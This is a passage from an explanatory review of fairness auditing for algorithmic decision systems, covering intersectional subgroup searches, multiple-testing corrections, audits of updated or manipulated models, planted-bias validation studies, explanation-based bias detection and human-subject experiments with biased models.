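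All these methods assume that the auditor knows which groups to compare. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which comparing approval rates by race alone or by sex alone reveals no unfairness. A model approves only Black men and White women, and the four combinations of race and sex are equally common.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
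|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both find no gap even when a model treats combinations of the two unequally, and this can happen without anyone intending it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments by Kearns and co-workers found that common methods for making models fair often equalised outcomes on each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between combinations.

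Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 combinations, and if a subgroup may leave some attributes open, such as "women over 40 of any race", there are 59,049. Kearns and colleagues therefore treat the audit as a search for the subgroup $g$ with the largest value of

$$P(g)\times|s_g-s|,$$

where $P(g)$ is the subgroup's share of the population, $s_g$ its selection rate and $s$ the overall rate. For Black men in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125.

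Weighting gaps by group size keeps the amount of data needed manageable. Each extra attribute doubles the number of combinations, but the sample needed to estimate all the weighted gaps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. But weighting also gives small groups almost no influence on the measure. If a model approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, that group's weighted gap is only 0.005.

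Computing time is the harder problem. If a subgroup's selection rate differs from everyone else's, membership of the subgroup helps to predict the model's decisions, and a rule that predicts the decisions from protected attributes alone picks out a subgroup that the model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues use this to prove that searching for such a subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance, even if no permitted rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this quickly in every case, even for rules as simple as "female and over 40".

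The same equivalence suggests a practical method, because people train predictive models all the time despite such results. The auditor trains a model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes, then measures the gap for the group it identifies. Kearns and colleagues did this with fast linear regressions on a dataset about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes. As with the search for discriminatory pairs, finding nothing does not prove that the audited model is fair. A linear regression on race and sex would miss the opening example unless the auditor added the combination of the two as an input, because neither attribute predicts the decision by itself.

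### Testing many subgroups

A search through thousands of subgroups will also find gaps due to chance. An auditor could even define a subgroup as "everyone the model got wrong" and accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to it. The auditor therefore has to limit the kinds of subgroup in advance and correct for the number of tests.

To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 1,024 subgroups, an auditor can divide 5% by 1,024 and use the result as the threshold for each test. This correction roughly triples the sample needed to detect a 5-point gap between two equally large groups, from 1,570 people per group to about 4,800. Finding enough people for every subgroup is harder. Each subgroup needs about 2,400 members even if the auditor compares it with everybody else, and 1,024 such subgroups contain almost 2.5 million people. Some subgroups may not have 2,400 members in the whole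 country. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also warns that extremely small subgroups bring their own statistical uncertainty.

An auditor who can accept a few false alarms among many correct findings can use the less demanding Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the pymetrics study applied to job positions. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) combines it with the bootstrap. The auditor draws many new samples from the audit data, with replacement, and calculates each subgroup's p-value from how much its gap varies across those samples. With large samples, this keeps the expected share of findings that are false alarms within the chosen level for subgroups that do not overlap, and for overlapping ones if the outcome is yes or no.

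When there are too many possible subgroups to test, the same paper recommends splitting the data. The auditor uses one part to find a few promising subgroups, for example with a decision tree, and tests only those on the other part, so the data that suggested a subgroup doesn't affect its test result. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes flagging individual subgroups from the simpler task of assessing all of them collectively. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model may need only the collective result, but a developer fixing the model has to know which subgroups it treats unfairly.

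*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* presents an active auditing method that estimates the largest gap between any two of $k$ groups. The method learns a rule for how the model's decisions compare across groups, without reconstructing the model. In the paper's bounds, halving the permitted error at most roughly doubles the number of queries, whereas with random sampling it quadruples the number. The bounds also depend on how complex the comparisons between groups can be, so the method does not always save queries. Companies may find it easier to accept because the auditor can estimate the gap accurately from answers that many different models could have given.

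### When the model changes after the audit

Companies often retrain their models, and auditors may learn little about the new version from an audit of the old one. Yan and Zhang show how little the audit answers can constrain a company. Suppose a model rejects everyone in one group, the other group contains 2,000 equally common types of applicant, and the auditor queries 1,000 of these types at random. The auditor's estimate of the gap in acceptance rates will be accurate, but the company can later reverse every decision about the other 1,000 types. This could move the gap by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any audit answer.

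An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate holds for every model consistent with the answers to its queries. Such an audit can need far more queries than measuring the model's current gap. In one example, a handful of random queries measures the gap to within 25 percentage points regardless of the number of applicant types, while a manipulation-proof audit must query a fixed share of all the types.

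Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that such an audit leaves the company almost unable to change its model, because so many answers determine the model nearly completely. They propose that the company instead tell the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, such as small decision trees. The auditor then looks for models of that kind with the same gap as the audited one. "Weak" auditing finds one such model, and "strong" auditing finds all of them, so the company can choose among them. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible from a limited sample whenever the list of candidate models is finite.

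Keeping the gap the same is a modest guarantee. If the old model had a 15-point gap, its approved successors will have one too. A successor could also keep the gap between men and women small while shifting most of the refusals onto Black women, so the auditor would have to repeat the subgroup tests.

An auditor can also keep running the betting test on a live stream of decisions. Chugg and colleagues prove that it still controls false alarms when the model or the population changes. If a gap opens and stays open, the gambler's wealth eventually reaches the limit, but the test may miss a gap that closes quickly.

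*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) ties the audit to the decisions customers receive. The company makes a cryptographic commitment to each query and answer, so it cannot alter them later. It then proves, without revealing the model, that the gap in selection rates between groups across those answers is below an agreed threshold. The proof covers only decisions already made, so a new model needs a new proof.

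### When auditors and users get different answers

Every sample size in this section assumes that the auditor sees the same decisions as everyone else. A company that recognises an audit may give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its users, and more queries may not expose this, as in Goyal and colleagues' simulation of a dishonest developer.

Independent knowledge of the task can help an auditor detect manipulated answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has collected cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a content filter ought to allow. Answers altered to look fair will tend to be wrong more often on these cases, so a suspiciously high error rate can expose the manipulation. This limits how much unfairness a company can hide but does not eliminate it.

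The auditor has to keep the cases private, because the researchers prove that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection. The auditor also has to decide how many errors to treat as suspicious. With a strict limit, the auditor may accuse an honest company whose model is simply inaccurate, while a loose limit makes a gap easier to hide.

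## Tests in which the unfairness was known in advance

An audit method can miss real unfairness, and it can accuse a fair system. To count either kind of mistake, researchers have to know which systems are unfair, and for a real lender or employer they usually don't. If a method flags 30 of 100 companies, nobody can tell from that number how many of the 30 are guilty or how many guilty companies it missed. Researchers therefore test their methods where they already know the answer, which they can arrange in three ways:

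- They can plant a disparity of known size in real data or results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did to check their audit of language models.
- They can simulate the people, the records and the decisions, so that they control every cause.
- They can use a randomised experiment on real decision makers, such as one that sends invented résumés to employers.

In the randomised experiment the discrimination is real. However, the researchers know only its average size, not which applicants suffered from it.

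### A fairness fix tested on real age discrimination

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier randomised experiment to test a common remedy for biased training data. In that experiment, the economists Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and otherwise comparable. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35% less often.

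Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. Employers had called back 18.7% of younger applicants and 14.0% of older ones, and fair employers would have treated the two groups alike. The researchers then trained a random forest and a neural network to imitate the employers. Each classifier selected the 16% of applicants it rated highest, to match the employers' overall callback rate.

The tested remedy, called equalising base rates, deletes from the training data randomly chosen older applicants who got no callback, until both age groups have the same callback rate. But the remaining records still contain the employers' biased decisions, and a test that uses those decisions as the correct answers will score the classifier higher for repeating them.

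The researchers measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates, or how often the classifier selects people who should not get a callback. To show how much biased labels can distort this gap, they invented an example in which 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, 20 older applicants missed out because of theirs, and the classifier selects 15 from each group.

| | Younger | Older | Gap |
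|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly selected, by the employers' labels | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 points |
| Wrongly selected, by corrected labels | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 5 of 80 (6.3%) | 31 points |

To correct the real labels, Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest to predict callbacks and estimated how much each applicant gained from being young:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat Y(x, \text{young}) - \hat Y(x, \text{old}).$$

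They then changed one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback, and repeated this until the two groups' callback rates were equal. They used $\hat\tau$ to choose which applicants to change. By the published counts, equalizing the rates takes about 408 changes in each group, or 2% of all records.

The table shows the random forest's results in percentage points. A positive gap means the classifier favoured younger applicants. For the last column, the researchers first removed some successful older applicants from the data to double the employers' discrimination.

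| Training data | Test labels | Gap | Gap, discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 | |
| Base rates equalised | Original | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Base rates equalised | Corrected | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | +1.7 | +4.9 |

Equalising base rates seemed to have removed the bias against older applicants, and even reversed it slightly, when measured against the employers' own decisions, but the bias was as large as before when measured against the corrected labels. The neural network's remaining gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Training on corrected labels instead cut the random forest's gap by 60%, from 4.2 to 1.7 points, and lowered its ranking accuracy by about one point.

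The researchers also resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. Real applicant pools often have such imbalances, but the experiment had been designed to avoid them. With equalised base rates, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points under the original labels, but younger applicants by 27 points under the corrected ones.

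The size of these reversals is doubtful. If only the test labels changed, as the paper describes, 408 changes in each group could move the random forest's gap by at most 5.5 points, even if the classifier had selected every person whose label changed. The reported move is 7.3 points, so something else probably differed between the two evaluations. The published procedure also corrects the older applicants with the smallest $\hat\tau$, which the paper defines as the ones whose age hurt them least. The paper's explanation implies the opposite choice, so this may be a misprint.

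The experiment shows that about 400 labels in each group were wrong, but the researchers had to guess which ones. They acknowledge that they don't know the applicants' true quality and that the correction could introduce biases of its own. This makes the 10% figure much less certain than the warning about biased labels, which is still sound because it follows from the arithmetic in the invented example.

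The classifiers were also poor at their task, with ranking accuracies of about 0.58 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. This is probably because comparable résumés leave little to learn from. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a résumé-screening tool can look neutral because it can't tell good applicants from bad ones.

*Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a related test that reversed the situation by making one group in the résumé data better qualified. Popular methods for equalising outcomes then created discrimination. The same remedy can therefore leave unfairness in place when the groups are equally qualified and cause it when they are not. An employer with only its own hiring records may not know which situation it is in.

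### Simulated lenders

Researchers can build discrimination by one route into a simulation and check whether a measure detects it. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* describes 10,000 artificial loan applicants whose overall make-up matches Palestinian banking statistics. In one version, being a woman directly lowered the log-odds of approval by 0.6, which would cut a 50% chance of approval to 35%.

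The paper's own measure, the causal harm rate, is the share of people who would get a different decision if their gender were changed, counting only effects that pass through routes the lender has declared unacceptable. It was 43%, while the selection-rate gap was 29 points and the equalised-odds gap was 18. The paper reports a similar pattern for German credit data, with a harm rate of 20% and gaps of 9 and 7 points. It concludes that ordinary measures understate this kind of harm.

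However, the 43% harm rate counts changes in both directions, while opposite changes cancel out in the 29-point gap. The penalty in this simulation always works against women, so the two figures should be close. They may differ because the classifier learned erratic effects from the data. Whatever the cause, the difference is weak evidence that the ordinary measure understated the harm.

The simulation is better evidence of a different weakness in ordinary measures, which is that a selection-rate gap can't be used to distinguish acceptable routes from unacceptable ones. In another version, gender affected approval only through debt and credit score, which the lender had declared acceptable. The approval rates were 32.1% for men and 25.5% for women, but the harm rate was zero.

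The causal measure can do this only if the auditor has the right causal graph. When the researchers left the direct effect of gender out of the graph, the harm rate fell from 43% to 1.2%, and the audit missed the discrimination. They also tested age as a proxy for gender by penalising applicants over 55, and reported a harm rate of 39%. But age is unrelated to gender in the published equations, so this penalty should not count as gender discrimination.

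### Simulated cities and a borrowed threshold

Regulators like fixed thresholds because they are simple to apply. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, tested whether a threshold that works in one population also works in another. They simulated cities of 800 people in which the protected group lived mostly in certain areas, and made the decisions fair in some cities and unfair in others.

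The audit compares people with similar merit who live in different areas. It counts a pair against the system when the person from the area with more protected-group members gets the worse decision, and gives more weight to pairs whose areas differ more. Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, so its score is above zero.

How far a fair system scores above zero depends on the city. Decisions can cluster by area for legitimate reasons, such as differences in local job markets. In some cities these clusters happen to coincide with the areas where the protected group lives, so even a fair system gets a high score.

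The researchers set a threshold that 5% of fair cities without such clusters would exceed, then applied it to cities with clusters. They also calculated a separate threshold for each city by repeatedly simulating fair decisions for its residents, and compared the two methods.

| | Area make-up and merit known | Both estimated from data |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities flagged, borrowed threshold | 21.0% | 9.2% |
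| Fair cities flagged, city's own threshold | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities flagged, borrowed threshold | 68.4% | 27.4% |
| Unfair cities flagged, city's own threshold | 43.8% | 22.4% |

One fair city scored 0.0468, so the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 would have wrongly flagged it as unfair, while its own threshold of 0.0508 would not. An unfair city scored 0.0405, so the borrowed threshold would have missed it, while its own threshold of 0.0396 would have flagged it.

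A larger sample helped only a little. When the researchers knew the area make-up and merit, a borrowed threshold flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 17.8% of those with 1,600. More residents make a city's score more precise, but they don't change the accidental overlap between its clusters and its protected group.

Setting a city's own threshold also requires a value judgement about how much variation between areas is legitimate. The researchers represented this choice by a grid, with a finer grid allowing for more local differences. With a 3 × 3 grid, and with area make-up and merit known, the audit flagged 46.6% of unfair cities and 4.4% of fair ones. With a 5 × 5 grid, it flagged only 14.6% of unfair cities, because much of the discrimination was also counted as legitimate local variation. Jafta and colleagues therefore want the regulator to choose the grid before anyone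 examines the decisions.

These results apply to a score whose fair value varies by place. The fair value of an impact ratio is 1 everywhere, so the four-fifths rule does not have quite the same problem. Even when it used each city's own threshold, the realistic version of the audit missed more than three quarters of the unfair cities.

### Explanations as detectors of biased predictions

For text, feature-importance scores apply to individual words. If a hate-speech filter gives the word "Muslim" a lot of weight, its prediction might be biased. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 versions of these scores on five language models and two collections of online comments. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be good evidence of hate speech.

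The researchers didn't plant any bias. They obtained the right answer by replacing the words that named a group and measuring how far the prediction moved:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label that the model originally chose, $g$ is the group named in the comment, $G$ is the set of groups and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment about group $g'$. For comments about race, the probability moved by an average of about 3 percentage points in both BERT, a small model that the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B, a larger model that they prompted without training it.

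The best explanations were good at identifying biased predictions. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers flagged the half of 4,000 predictions in which a gradient-based explanation gave the most weight to a racial word. They compared this method with asking language models whether each prediction had relied on bias or stereotypes.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average movement if flagged (points) | Average movement if not flagged (points) |
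|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based explanation | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked about its own predictions | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about Qwen's predictions | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |

When Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions, the ones it flagged were less biased than the ones it passed. Explanation methods that averaged positive and negative contributions did considerably worse than those that used only the size of the contributions. Some of the explanation methods' success is unsurprising, because occlusion, one of the best, is very similar to the replacement test whose results it was used to predict. Occlusion deletes a word and records how the prediction changes.

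Explanations were unreliable for choosing a fairer model. The researchers had seven versions of each smaller model and four of each larger one, most of them altered to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average weight the explanations gave to group words in a validation sample of 200 or 500 comments, then compared that ranking with the versions' unfairness on separate test comments. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of replacing the group words in the validation sample and measuring how much the model's output changed. For the larger models, the simpler approach ranked the versions in exactly the right order, although that is easier with only four versions.

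Neither approach predicted which versions would have the smallest gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups. One kind of unfairness can shrink while the other grows, as happened with one version of BERT. Training it on comments with swapped group words reduced its average movement for race from 3.2 points to 0.5, but its gap in false negative rates between comments about Black and White people grew from 10 points to 18.

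**Reducing bias.** Here explanations helped. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}},$$

where $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the weight that an explanation gives to group words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This consistently reduced the gaps in false negative rates, often with little or no loss of accuracy, though other measures improved only for some groups. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues had found that suppressing such features could damage both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they chose $\alpha$. They looked for a good balance of accuracy and fairness, while the earlier study considered only accuracy.

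Training a model to get a low score from an explanation method may also make that method less useful for auditing the model. When models were trained with penalties based on attention (roughly, how strongly a model links one word to another), attention-based explanations became much worse at finding the remaining bias. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient size still worked. An auditor should therefore ask which explanation method the developer used in training and rely on a different one.

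### People who are shown an unfair model

Explanations are often meant to help people, such as loan officers, notice a biased recommendation and overrule it. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which more than 160 online workers saw predictions of reoffending from a model trained on the COMPAS data. For some workers, the model was trained on the original data, and being Black counted towards a prediction of reoffending. For the others, the researchers had first processed the data to remove most of this effect.

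The workers noticed different problems depending on the kind of explanation they saw. Explanations of a single case, such as "changing this person's race changes the prediction", can help people notice that a model treated one defendant less fairly than another. Descriptions of how the whole model works tended to make people more confident that it was fair. The workers' existing opinions about algorithms also affected their judgements.

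Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people also notice bias that works through a proxy. They took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender and university. They assigned the genders so that 40% of women and 60% of men had repaid on time. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender.

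The 350 participants each judged ten loan applications with a model's advice. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of five women and three of five men, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants saw the applicant's gender and others saw the applicant's university. Some also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. The researchers then told everyone that the model was biased, told some which universities were linked to women, and gave everyone ten more applications.

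| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Chart alone: noticing unfairness | Improved | No significant change |
| Chart alone: equality of participants' decisions | Worse | Worse |
| Warning of bias added to chart: equality of decisions | No significant change | Improved |

People who saw the chart recognised bias when the label was "gender" but not when it was a college. In both cases, the chart led them to approve fewer women. Some participants adopted the model's bias as their own opinion and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after the warning, one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

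The warning mostly undid harm that the chart had caused. People who had both the chart and the warning were better at recognising the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly more equal. Everyone received the warning after ten applications, so some of the change could have come from practice. With or without a chart, participants' decisions were consistently fairer than the model's.

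Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a much cruder model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups and asked each participant to judge eight candidates. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the actual results of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

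Participants with the most information agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also reported trusting it more than the group with the least information did.

The results on fairness are less clear. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model 3.9 for fairness across races, and the other two groups each rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or sex, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

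These results are consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that people noticed direct bias. The chart in that study showed the weight on gender, while the charts in the bar exam study left out the only two inputs that mattered. More worryingly, in both experiments, extra information made people follow a biased model more often.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers made the groups comparable by giving each criminal history to artificial candidates of each race and sex. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the display than without any help.

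But this AI was not biased. The researchers balanced its recommendations and chose at random how much bias the display would show. Adding the display improved fairness only marginally over the same balanced recommendations alone. The experiment suggests that a reminder about bias, together with even-handed advice, can make people fairer. It doesn't show that people can use an explanation to find real bias.

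### How closely these tests resemble real unfairness

Planted unfairness is usually large. The bar exam model failed every Black man. In the simulated cities, moving from an area with no protected-group members to one where everyone belonged to the group would have raised a 50% chance of a bad decision to 78%. By contrast, the large résumé experiment on US employers found a racial gap in callbacks of about 2 percentage points. A method that detects a large planted effect may still miss a gap that small, though one that fails even on the large effect is very unlikely to find it.

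Planted unfairness also tends to have a single cause. In the loan experiment, the women's colleges had a correlation with gender of at least 0.27 in absolute value, while no other numerical input exceeded 0.014. Real models can combine many weak proxies, and a chart showing each as a short bar would probably be even harder for a loan officer to interpret. But an experienced loan officer might know more about proxies than the online participants did.

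Simulations can make a method look better than it is when the data and the audit share the same assumptions. The causal harm rate worked when the auditor used the graph that had generated the applicants, and failed when the auditor's graph was missing one arrow. Jafta and colleagues made their test harder by giving merit a geographic pattern that their audit could not represent exactly. This is probably one reason their detection rates look so modest, and it makes those rates more believable.

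The age experiment comes closest to real unfairness, because actual employers made the decisions. But the applicants were invented and balanced, the researchers trained the classifiers themselves, and the data cover one kind of discrimination in a few kinds of job. A real hiring model would learn from people whose age is linked to their experience, skills and choice of job.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by planting disparities in the records of the system under audit. For example, the auditor could copy a lender's decisions, change a random 2% of one group's approvals to refusals, and check whether the method detects the change. Repeating this with larger changes, and with changes that affect only people in certain postcodes, would show how large a disparity must be for this audit to find it. The original records may already contain unfairness of unknown size, so the auditor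 should check how much the measured gap changes, as well as whether the altered records fail the test.
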